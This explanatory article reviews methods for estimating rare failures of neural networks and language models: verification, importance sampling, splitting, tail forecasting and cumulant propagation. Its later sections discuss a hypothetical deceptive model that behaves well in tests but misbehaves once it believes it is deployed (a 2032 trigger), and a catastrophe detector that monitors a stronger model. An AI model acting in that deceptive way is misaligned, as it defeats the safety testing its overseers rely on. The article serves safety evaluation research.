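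The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now builds tools that AI agents can use to verify software and hardware. It is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, and has dropped a planned second call for uses in areas such as energy and supply chains. The change leaves the original idea of gatekeepers for powerful AI largely untested.

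### What cheap proofs change

During 2026, AI systems became able to write very long proofs in languages such as Lean. A small program checks every step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. This makes the verifier in Dalrymple and colleagues' scheme much more practical. It helps less with the specification and the world model, because a proof checker can't determine whether a statement describes what people want. For example, if someone mistakenly defines an empty input set, every network provably satisfies any property on it. Ammann expects trust to shift to the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to review carefully.

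Unlike a famous theorem, which usually follows from ideas that a mathematician or an AI can discover, a property of a trained network may hold only because billions of particular weights happen to combine in the right way. The NP-completeness result suggests that this can be a barrier to proof, because under a standard assumption in computer science, some networks have true properties with no short proof in any proof system. A better mathematician or AI can't find a short proof where none exists, or prove a property that is false. In VNN-COMP, 662 of the 1,080 sentence-classifier properties were false. Calculating an average failure probability from the weights may be easier than proving that no failure exists.

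VNN-COMP offers some direct evidence of what AI adds. Two people at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write the second-placed verifier, Vibecheck, over two months. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and had no incorrect answers. AI therefore made building an excellent verifier much less work. But Vibecheck relies mostly on known techniques, and it settled only 55.5% of the vision-transformer problems, compared with 61.5% for the winner. It also doesn't produce proofs that an independent program can check, which the organisers hope to require from all verifiers eventually.

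Proofs that are easy to produce are likely to matter sooner for the ordinary software around a network than for the network itself. One aim of ARIA's new projects is to contain AI agents. A developer can specify exactly which files and connections an agent may use, and a proof that the surrounding software enforces those limits doesn't depend on the agent's weights.

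## Can rare failures be estimated without waiting for them to occur?

Testers can often estimate the probability of a failure that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. They can make the failure more common during testing and then correct the estimate, or they can extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a test to the even riskier ones expected under heavier use. Both approaches require only running the network and observing its outputs or output probabilities, so they work on models far too large for formal verification. But they give estimates and forecasts, not bounds, and the result can be far too low if the test misses one way of failing.

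### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outputs from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then reweights them to recover the original rate. Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the model under test gives answer $y$ to a fixed request, and $Q(y)$ the probability that an altered version of the model gives the same answer. The per-query failure probability is the sum of $P(y)$ over all failures. Multiplying and dividing each term by $Q(y)$ leaves the sum unchanged:

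$$p=\sum_y P(y)\,C(y)=\sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,C(y).$$

The right-hand side is an average over answers from the altered version, in which each failure counts with a weight of $P(y)/Q(y)$. Testers can therefore draw $N$ answers $y_i$ from the altered version and calculate

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}\,C(y_i).$$

Both probabilities are easy to compute, since each is a product of token probabilities. The estimate is unbiased (it equals $p$ on average over many repetitions) as long as the altered version can produce every failure that the original can.

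Suppose a chatbot has only two harmful answers to a request for help with fraud. It writes an email with probability two in a million and a phone script with probability eight in a million, so the probability of a harmful answer, $p$, is one in 100,000. An altered version writes the email 10% of the time and the script 40% of the time. Each answer's weight is its original probability divided by its altered probability, which is 0.00002 for both. In 1,000 samples from the altered version, testers would see about 500 harmful answers and estimate $p$ as $500\times0.00002/1{,}000=0.00001$, with a typical error of 3%. They would need 100 million samples from the original chatbot to be that precise.

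### Why a low estimate can look reliable

The example works because the alteration multiplies the probability of both harmful answers by the same factor. Suppose instead that the altered version writes the email in half of its answers but the script only once in 100 million. With 1,000 samples, testers will almost always see about 500 emails and no scripts, and estimate 0.000002, a fifth of the true value. The method is still unbiased because about one repetition in 100,000 finds a script, whose weight of 800 raises that repetition's estimate to 80%.

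Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2}=\frac1N\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

Here $r$ is the share of the altered version's answers that are failures, and $\chi^2$ measures how much its mix of failures differs from the original mix. $\chi^2$ is zero in the good example and about 32 million in the bad one, where reaching an error of 10% would take 6.4 billion samples, 640 times as many as plain sampling. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) also warns that importance sampling can do much worse than plain sampling when a rare event has more than one likely form.

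Testers often check the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of failure $i$. It drops when a few weights are much larger than the rest. In the bad example, it is 500, the highest possible value, because all 500 emails have the same weight. No check on the observed weights can reveal a kind of failure that is missing from the sample.

Engineers who test self-driving software in simulation face the same problem. A simulated scenario is a list of numbers, such as speeds and distances, and importance sampling makes the dangerous values more common. Arief and colleagues proved in a simple case that the resulting estimate can be far too low. Suppose another car's behaviour is described by one number with a standard normal distribution, and the self-driving car crashes if that number is above 4 or below −3. The true crash probability is 0.138%. If testers know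 only about the upper region and centre their samples on 4, a sample lands below −3 about once in 800 billion tries. Their estimate settles at 0.003%, about 44 times too low, and the usual error calculation does not reveal the mistake.

Deep-PrAE aims to give an upper limit on the failure probability instead of a best guess. It runs the system on scenarios spread widely over the possible range and trains a classifier to mark out a region that contains every failure. It then uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of that region, which also contains some safe scenarios, so the result errs on the high side. For the region to contain every failure, any scenario more severe than one that causes a crash must also cause a crash. This is plausible when severity means harder braking or shorter distances, but there is no obvious way to rank the wording of chatbot requests by severity.

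### Importance sampling for chatbots

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often language models give harmful answers. They altered each model to fail more often, sampled answers from the altered version, had an automated judge mark them, and reweighted the results. A stronger alteration produces more failures but makes the weights more uneven, so they used a tenth of the requests to choose a version that balanced the two.

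The results agreed with those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues could estimate failure probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. With plain sampling, that many samples would have had only a 5% chance of including even one failure. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in answers to harmless questions. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems.

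These tests provide little evidence about much rarer failures. The reference values came from 10,000 plain samples per request, which contain only one failure on average when the rate is one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues left out requests whose reference samples contained no failures. For one request to Phi-4, they report a probability of five in a trillion, which is too small to confirm by plain sampling.

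Yang and colleagues got around this by studying events whose probability they could work out in another way, such as the appearance of a particular token $v$ somewhere in a text of $L$ tokens. At each step of an ordinary run, the model computes the probability that $v$ comes next. The sum of these probabilities, up to the first time $v$ appears, equals the probability of the event on average:

$$p=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}P(v\mid y_1,\dots,y_{\ell-1})\;\mathbf 1[v\text{ has not yet appeared}]\right].$$

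Every ordinary run therefore improves the reference value, even if $v$ never appears in it.

Yang and colleagues tested their form of importance sampling on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in GPT-2 and a Gemma 2 model with 2.6 billion weights. For tokens with probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the altered model. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than $10^{-7}$ were typically within a factor of 16 of the truth, which is precise enough to tell one in a billion from one in a million. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) presents a rival method that searches by making local changes to a text. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, that method found no examples of events rarer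 than about $10^{-5}$.

However, it is harder to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers than how often it produces a particular token. The token's probability shows which changes to the model would make that output more common, but there is no equally direct signal for harm.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) retested Angell and colleagues' importance-sampling estimator on three categories of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B. With 1,024 samples per run, the estimator's average over five runs was off by 31%, 44% and 129%. Plain sampling with the same budget, also averaged over five runs, would typically have been off by only about 9%, 7% and 28%, because the failures were fairly common, with rates of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. The test therefore shows that importance sampling can be a poor choice for fairly common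 failures, but it is weak evidence about rare ones.

Liu and colleagues found a more serious problem when the definition of failure changes. They collected samples for one definition of a toxic story and reused them for a broader one. The importance sampling estimate was 58% too low, because the altered version of the model rarely wrote the stories that only the broader definition covered. A company that tightens its rules on harmful content would therefore have to build a new altered version and sample again.

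### Splitting one rare event into several common ones

Multilevel splitting avoids the need for an altered model. Physicists introduced it in the 1950s to study the transmission of particles and the shapes of long molecules, according to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*. It needs a score $s$ that measures how close a case is to failure, with failure at $s\ge\tau$. If $L_0<L_1<\dots<L_K$ are levels of this score, starting at minus infinity and ending at $\tau$, then

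$$\Pr(s\ge\tau)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr\big(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}\big).$$

Each factor can be large enough to measure with a modest sample even if the product is tiny. The adaptive version, which Parulekar and Liu also use, chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Run the system on 1,000 random inputs and compute the score of each.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top 10% reach, and discard the other inputs.
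3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again, then make random changes to the copies. Reject any change that takes a copy below the level, and accept the others at a rate that preserves the original distribution above it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 10% of the inputs cause a failure, then multiply the shares.

If it takes five levels before 100 of the 1,000 inputs cause a failure, the estimate is $0.1^5\times0.1$, or one in a million, from about 6,000 runs. If the copies were independent, the typical error would be about 23%, and plain sampling would need roughly 19 million runs to match that. In practice, the error is larger because the copies resemble the inputs they were made from.

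*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) used multilevel splitting to estimate how often a small random change to an image causes a classifier to mislabel it. A formal verifier instead determines whether any small change can cause such an error.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, adapted it to chatbots whose weights are secret. They estimated how often a prompt causes an extremely long or repetitive answer, using as few as 200 evaluations. They tested ten open models on both behaviours, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on long answers. But their prompts came from an artificial distribution that is easy to sample and adjust, not from people, so they describe the probabilities as controlled measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users would see such answers.

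Liu and colleagues instead apply splitting to the answer as the model writes it. Suppose the model has begun 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two look more likely to turn harmful. The method can continue 50 copies of those two with a weight of 0.0004 each, and 50 of the others with a weight of 0.0196 each. Each group keeps its total weight. If five of the copies of those two end in harmful answers, they add $5\times0.0004=0.2\%$ to the estimated failure rate. All the text comes from the unaltered model, so the samples remain valid when the definition of failure changes. In the toxic-story test, the best-guided versions gave estimates within a few percent of the reference for the broader definition.

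The gain in efficiency was small. For a toxic story with a probability of about one in 80,000, the best version needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. Its estimates, averaged over 40 runs, came within a few percent of the reference value, but the error in a single run was typically larger than the probability being estimated.

Splitting also needs a meaningful measure of closeness to failure, which some failures don't have. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes important data, where there may be no partial sign of the failure before it happens. Like importance sampling, splitting can also miss an entire kind of failure. If one kind produces many near misses and another produces none, splitting discards the inputs that might have led to the second kind at the early levels. Arief and colleagues warn that the result can again be an underestimate that looks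 reliable.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

Importance sampling and splitting both cause failures on purpose. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that this can be dangerous in itself if the failures are severe. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues can work without observing any failure, provided that testers can compute each query's failure probability. From $m$ test queries it forecasts the worst-query risk among $n$ queries in use:

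1. Measure the per-query failure probability $p$ of each test query, from token probabilities or by repeated sampling.
2. Turn each one into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. The share of all queries that score at least as high as the $i$-th highest is about $i/(m+1)$. Fit a straight line, $\ln(\text{share})=a\psi+b$.
4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, which gives the score $\psi_n=-(\ln n+b)/a$.
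5. Convert that score back into a probability, $p_n=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. The highest values in large samples from many distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of values above a score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises.

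Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives a line on which the top 1% of queries have a $p$ of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% have a $p$ of at least one in 10,000. The fit is then $a\approx-5.68$ and $b\approx-19.5$, and the forecasts are:

| Number of queries | Score $\psi_n$ | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
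| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

The method predicts that 100,000 queries would include one that fails about once in 60 tries, although no test query was likely to fail even once in 1,000. The double logarithm keeps the predicted probability below 100%. Extrapolating $\ln p$ in a straight line instead would raise the prediction a hundredfold with each row, reaching an impossible 10,000% at a million queries.

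Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024 and up to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a log-normal distribution fitted to all the test queries gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error from 2.2 to 1.3 orders of magnitude for forecasts of the riskiest of 10,000 queries.

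Most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues' estimator could reduce the compute such tests need. They closely predicted the worst-case risk among 70% of 7,725 reworded requests from its estimates for the other 30%.

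The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a day of ChatGPT traffic would be a more than millionfold increase, and nobody has tested whether the straight line holds that far.

### When the test contains none of the dangerous queries

Schwarzer and Niekum identify a problem that a better-fitted line can't solve. Suppose that in the example above, one query in 20,000 is of an unusual kind that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing no such queries. The forecast for 100,000 queries would still be 1.7%, but about five of those queries would be unusual, and the true worst-query risk would be 50%. If the model's behaviour on common queries carries no information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common ones can predict the risk from the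 rare ones.

They split the forecast error, measured on the score scale, as follows:

$$\text{forecast}-\text{actual highest score}=T+C-G+\text{remainder}.$$

$T$ is noise, because the ten highest test scores depend partly on chance. Its distribution is the same for every model except for its scale, and with Jones and colleagues' settings it makes forecasts slightly too high on average. $C$ comes from the shape of the tail. The forecast is too low if the highest scores curve upwards from the straight line, and too high if they curve downwards. $G$ comes from rare kinds of query that the test missed. It is never negative, so it can only make the forecast too low.

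To see whether this matters in practice, Schwarzer and Niekum used real user prompts that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights. The true value was 5 to 246 times the forecast.

Those factors measure each model's forecast at the number of queries where it did worst, and they come from tests of only 44 prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used. With 5,000 test prompts, forecasts for four of five risk scores on WildChat were too high on average. Some of those scores seem to have a natural maximum, which the straight line overshoots. The experiments therefore show that forecasts from small tests can be dangerously low on real prompts, but not that they always are.

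### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum train the model to make its rare failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of queries at random into a small "test" and a large "deployment", forecast the highest deployment scores from the test, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the squared forecast error. A model could reduce this error by becoming riskier in a predictable way. In one run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore uses only the parts of each adjustment that would lower a risk score.

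The new method was tested on a language model that has to keep a password secret and on an agent that has to cross a grid without stepping into traps. Both experiments included a rare, dangerous kind of task that small tests would usually miss. On new tasks, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 for the password and 14 for the grid, so the error itself fell by factors of about 8 and 4. Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the risk scores, reduced the squared error for the password by a factor of less than 6. For the grid, ordinary training to improve the agent's performance did as well as the new method, reducing the squared error by a factor of 15.

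In the password game, both kinds of training also lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. An accurate forecast hardly matters then, because the predicted failure would never happen. A gentler version of the method changes the model much less and leaves more of the risk in place, so it is a better test of whether forecasts can become useful. On the toxic WildChat prompts, it cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. In earlier runs on such prompts, both the main method and ordinary safety training had ruined the models, which answered mostly in asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count those runs as evidence.

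A model may also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer. The score in the password game covers only the first token of the answer, so a model could leak the password later in the answer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer answers from a model with 4 billion weights. The original model leaked the password in 388, and the trained model leaked it in none. But each new risk score would need a similar check. The largest model they trained also had only 8 billion weights.

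Failures that nobody has thought of remain the hardest to forecast. The method requires training on a large set of queries that includes the rare, dangerous kinds, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on new examples of the kinds they had trained on. A developer with such a set can use it to make later forecasts from small tests more accurate. If a dangerous kind of query is missing from both the training set and the test, the method gives no reason to expect the forecast to account for it.

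## Can the probability of a failure be calculated from the network's weights?

For small networks with random weights, researchers can calculate the probability of a rare output more accurately than they could estimate it by sampling with the same amount of computation. Nobody can yet do this for a trained language model. For trained models, the best methods that don't search for failures still run the model on ordinary inputs, then extrapolate from its activations under assumptions that are only roughly true. All these methods give estimates, not bounds. They are attractive because they could reveal a failure that testers can't produce a single example of.

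### Failures that no search can find

Importance sampling and splitting usually have to find some failures before they can estimate how common failures are. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a case where that may be impossible. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input convincingly shows that the year is 2032. Testers can change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model may detect other details that don't fit, such as the name of the president.

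Wu and Hilton give a cleaner example from cryptography. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into 256 random-looking bits. If a network computes this function and fails only when the output is one particular value, no known search would find an input that causes the failure. Yet anyone who recognises the function inside the network can treat its output as random and estimate the failure probability at $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$.

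In 2024 the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit research group where Hilton works, proposed looking for such structure in trained networks. Its example is a detector that flags an action only if the action is "too large" in 20 specific directions at once. For each direction, researchers might find a feature, meaning a pattern of activations, that pushes the model's action that way. If each feature is active on one input in 100, and the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active together is

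$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^{20}=10^{-40}.$$

No amount of testing could measure a probability as small as $10^{-40}$, but this answer depends almost entirely on the assumption that the 20 features are independent. If they were always active together, the probability would be 1%. If one input in a million were about a topic that activates all of them, the probability would be at least one in a million, which is $10^{34}$ times the first answer. Researchers would have to find out what the features have in common as well as how often each is active.

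Hilton applies the same idea to the model that waits for 2032. Testers can randomly fill in the future president's name and other details they can't guess or fake, so that at least a few of the resulting documents would be convincing. An inspector might then find three neurons that each check one detail, and see that the bad behaviour follows when all three are active, without needing a document that activates them all.

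### The catastrophe detector

The Alignment Research Center's proposal needs a program that detects catastrophic actions. By default, this detector would be a weaker AI system that people already trust. It could spend longer on each action than the stronger model did, question the stronger model about it, run experiments, and flag any part it doesn't understand. If the detector is also a neural network, it and the stronger model form one larger network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and the calculation covers the whole network.

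The detector can still be useful if it misses most catastrophic actions. The Center is mainly worried about a deceptive model, one that behaves well in tests in order to cause harm later. Such a model would occasionally mistake a test for real use. Suppose this leads to a catastrophic action on one test input in a billion, and the detector catches 1% of such actions. The calculated probability is then one in 100 billion. That is a hundred times too low, but it should still be far higher than for a harmless model, which would hardly ever produce such a complex action by accident.

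The Center itself raises two doubts about this. A much more capable model might take harmful actions that the detector could not recognise, so the calculation would leave them out. The detector might also flag harmless actions, just as image classifiers mislabel slightly altered photographs. In the example above, false alarms on a harmless model would have to be rarer than one in 100 billion. The Center still thinks that estimation methods are more likely to fail than the search for a useful detector, and has given detectors lower priority.

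### Predicting a rare token

Experiments avoid the problem by using a failure that a program can check exactly. Wu and Hilton took language models with one, two and four layers, run at temperature 0, and asked how often a random input makes the model output a particular token. They used eight kinds of input, including strings of English words and snippets of Python code, and drew each input token independently. For each kind, they picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method for estimating these probabilities could run the model about 65,536 times, which is too few for plain sampling to measure them.

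Two of the methods, both forms of importance sampling, search for inputs that produce the target token and then reweight the results. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts the probability of each input token separately, favouring tokens that raise the target's score. It can't represent combinations of tokens, so it works poorly if the target appears only when, for example, the last two input tokens are the same. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the target's score, so it can find such combinations.

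Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) doesn't search for inputs at all:

1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the 512 activations from which it computes its final scores.
2. Change the coordinates so that the activations are uncorrelated and all vary by the same amount.
3. Find the smallest departure from the average activations that would make the model output the target token, and note its direction.
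4. Split each recorded set of activations into a part $a$ along that direction and a remainder $b$.
5. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, including those from different inputs, and report the share of the $n^2$ combinations that produce the target token.

Suppose the token appears only if $a$ and $b$ each meet a condition, and each condition holds independently for one input in 1,000. The true probability is one in a million, so 65,536 ordinary runs have only a 6% chance of including a success. But about 66 of those runs meet the condition on $a$, and about 66 meet the condition on $b$. Pairing every $a$ with every $b$ therefore gives roughly $66\times66=4{,}356$ successes out of 4.3 billion combinations, or one in a million. A sorting trick counts them without checking each combination. Recombination adds nothing if only $a$ matters, and it gives the wrong answer if $a$ and $b$ depend on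 each other, which they still can after Step 2 removes their correlation.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by the loss $p/q-\ln(p/q)-1$. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, and one ten times too low costs 6.7. The averages over all eight kinds of input were:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
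| Bell curve fitted to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The searches did best, and MHIS overtook ITGIS in the larger models, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. MHIS still had a loss of 1.48, the same as an estimate 11 times too high would have. QLD improved with many more runs but levelled off while still performing worse than the searches, so its independence assumption had limited its accuracy, in addition to chance.

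Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD despite these results, because the searches would find no failures on the SHA-256 network and so would do no better than a guess. Even when a search does find failures, developers can use them only for ordinary adversarial training, which adds them to the training data. An estimate that doesn't depend on examples could give developers a new quantity to reduce during training.

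### Splitting inside the network

Parulekar and Liu found two reasons to distrust this ranking. The public code for QLD had a bug that made its results worse. More importantly, the searches often found no input that produced the target and returned an estimate of zero, for which the loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton had dealt with this by fitting a correction to each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens, which an auditor trying to find such probabilities wouldn't have.

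Parulekar and Liu used a loss that stays finite at zero, and added their own method, which applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of inputs. The method starts with 2,000 sets of activations from ordinary inputs and scores each by how far the target token is from being the model's top prediction. Each round keeps the closest 40%, copies them, and makes 900 small random changes to each copy. Reaching a one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 rounds.

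Which method looks better depends on how the loss treats underestimates:

| Model | Equal penalties: splitting | Equal penalties: QLD | Underestimates cost more: splitting | Underestimates cost more: QLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 17 | 67 | 670 | 8 |
| Two layers | 51 | 54 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| Four layers | 28 | 47 | 4,547 | 857 |

QLD tends to estimate too high, especially for the rarest tokens, so it does better when underestimates are penalized more than overestimates. It is also 300 to 400 times faster than splitting. Without the correction, the searches did far worse than QLD or splitting under both losses. Even when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, their average losses on the four-layer model were 380 and 707.

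The advantage of splitting under equal penalties is less certain than it appears in the table. For a token with a probability of one in a billion, the reference value is estimated from about four occurrences in 4.3 billion runs, so it could easily be off by half. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable reference values, splitting no longer beat QLD on every model, although it still did better on the rarest remaining tokens.

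The random moves require an assumption about which activations are plausible, and the results are very sensitive to it. In a check on 12 tokens with hexadecimal text as input, assuming a bell curve made 11 of the 12 estimates at least a thousand times too low. The heavier-tailed distribution used in the main experiments did so for only one. The sampler may also reach activations that no text can produce, as formal verifiers of language filters do. Working with activations removes the need to find a failing input, but it requires an assumption about the tail, where there are few data to check it.

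### Passing a distribution through the layers

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), from the Alignment Research Center, develops a method called cumulant propagation that, unlike the methods described so far, never runs the model. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the most basic kind of deep network, with only weights and a simple rule such as the ReLU in each layer. Cumulant propagation carries a description of all inputs through these layers, instead of a single input.

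The description consists of numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the average of each activation. The second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, which measure how much activations vary and how they vary together. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness, and higher orders measure finer departures from a bell curve. For a Gaussian distribution, which is a bell curve in any number of dimensions, all cumulants above the second order are zero.

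Take one neuron with two independent inputs, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and weights 0.6 and 0.8. Before the ReLU, the neuron holds $z=0.6x_1+0.8x_2$. Its mean is 0 and its variance is $0.6^2+0.8^2=1$, and it is exactly Gaussian. For any Gaussian $z$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the output of the ReLU satisfies

$$\mathbb E[\max(0,z)]=\mu\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)+\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \mathbb E[\max(0,z)^2]=(\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)+\mu\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

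where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ the area under it to the left of a point. With $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, the mean is 0.399, and the variance is $0.5-0.399^2=0.341$. Averaging 10,000 random runs would give the same mean with a typical error of 0.006.

A layer has many such neurons, and the method also needs their covariances. To a first approximation, the ReLU multiplies the covariance of two neurons by each neuron's probability of being active. Both probabilities are one half here, so the covariance falls to a quarter of its value. In a layer 256 neurons wide, two neurons typically have a correlation of around 1/16. With unit variances, the approximation gives a covariance of 0.0156 after the ReLU, and the exact value is 0.0159. Wider layers have smaller correlations, so the approximation improves with width.

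The next layer adds up many of these outputs. A sum of many weakly related numbers is close to Gaussian, so the method can repeat the same steps with the new means and covariances. "Close" isn't good enough for rare events, however. If $z$ has mean 0, variance 1 and a small third cumulant $\kappa_3$, the chance that it exceeds a threshold $t$ is roughly

$$\Pr(z>t)\approx 1-\Phi(t)+\frac{\kappa_3}{6}\,(t^2-1)\,\varphi(t).$$

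With $\kappa_3=0.1$, the correction barely changes the chance of exceeding 0, from 50% to 49.3%, but it raises the chance of exceeding 3 by 44%, from 0.135% to 0.194%. With $\kappa_3=-0.3$, the formula gives a negative probability of exceeding 3, which shows that a short series of corrections eventually becomes unreliable in the tail.

The method therefore tracks cumulants up to a chosen order $K$. In a network of width $n$, each extra order multiplies the work by about $n$ and divides the mean squared error by about $n$. The main theorem concerns networks with a fixed number of layers and weights drawn independently from a Gaussian with variance $2/n$. To estimate the average output over Gaussian inputs with a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$, the two approaches need

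$$\text{sampling: }O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right),\qquad \text{cumulant propagation: }O\!\left(\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

steps. The gain is thus a factor of the width, up to constants that the theorem leaves open. It applies when $\varepsilon^2$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/n^2$ but no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$.

The proof also requires each neuron's activation function to be a polynomial. The ReLU is not one, although Wu and colleagues expect the result to extend to it. The error is averaged over random choices of weights, so the theorem puts no limit on the error for any given network. At most 1% of random networks can have a squared error more than 100 times the average, but the theorem doesn't identify which ones.

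### Tests against sampling

The tests used ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, with reference values computed from 17 billion random inputs. For networks with two hidden layers and the full width, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, measured in arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, they were usually 10 to 100 times as efficient, and sometimes more than 100. With eight, the method began to do worse than sampling at $K=4$. In running time, the method did worse than these figures suggest, which Wu and colleagues attribute to inefficient code.

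For rare events, they replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a neuron's value exceeds 3 and estimated how often it does. In a network with four hidden layers, the calculation took as much compute as 5,695 random runs. For events with a probability of about 1.8 in a million, the calculation's typical error was under 30%. That many random runs would include no such event 99% of the time, and the typical error of an estimate based on them would be ten times the probability. Sampling would need about 1,100 times as many runs to reduce the error to 30%.

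The advantage over sampling therefore grows as events become rarer, but for probabilities below about two in 100 million, the calculation did no better than an estimate of zero. A comparison with simpler methods confirmed that lopsidedness matters. Fitting a bell curve to sampled values of the last neuron did worse than a fit that also used their sampled third cumulant, which measures lopsidedness. Cumulant propagation did better still because it computed the third cumulant more accurately.

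### From random weights to trained ones

A network with random weights does nothing useful, so nobody needs to know its failure rate. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Center's summary of the work, compares the random case to the base case of a proof by induction. Handling training would be the inductive step, which the Center expects to be much harder.

One obstacle is that training can create connections between layers that a layer-by-layer description misses. The Center's example is a network whose first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input and passes on both the input and the answer. The second layer computes the same property again and checks that the two answers match, which they always do. But a method that keeps only a simple summary of each layer treats the answers as independent coin flips and predicts a match half the time. If the network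 fails whenever the answers differ, the method estimates a 50% chance of failure when the true chance is zero.

Depth is another obstacle. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's mean squared error grows no faster than $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, so doubling the depth at $K=3$ could multiply it by eight. Sampling error doesn't grow with depth. The Alignment Research Center has opened a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve its algorithms for random networks. *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026) describes one entry, which tackles networks far deeper than the 12 layers that Wu and colleagues tried. Anthropic's Claude proposed the entry's experiments and wrote the code. Language models also contain operations that these MLPs lack, and their inputs are text, whose distribution nobody can describe with a formula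 as simple as a Gaussian.

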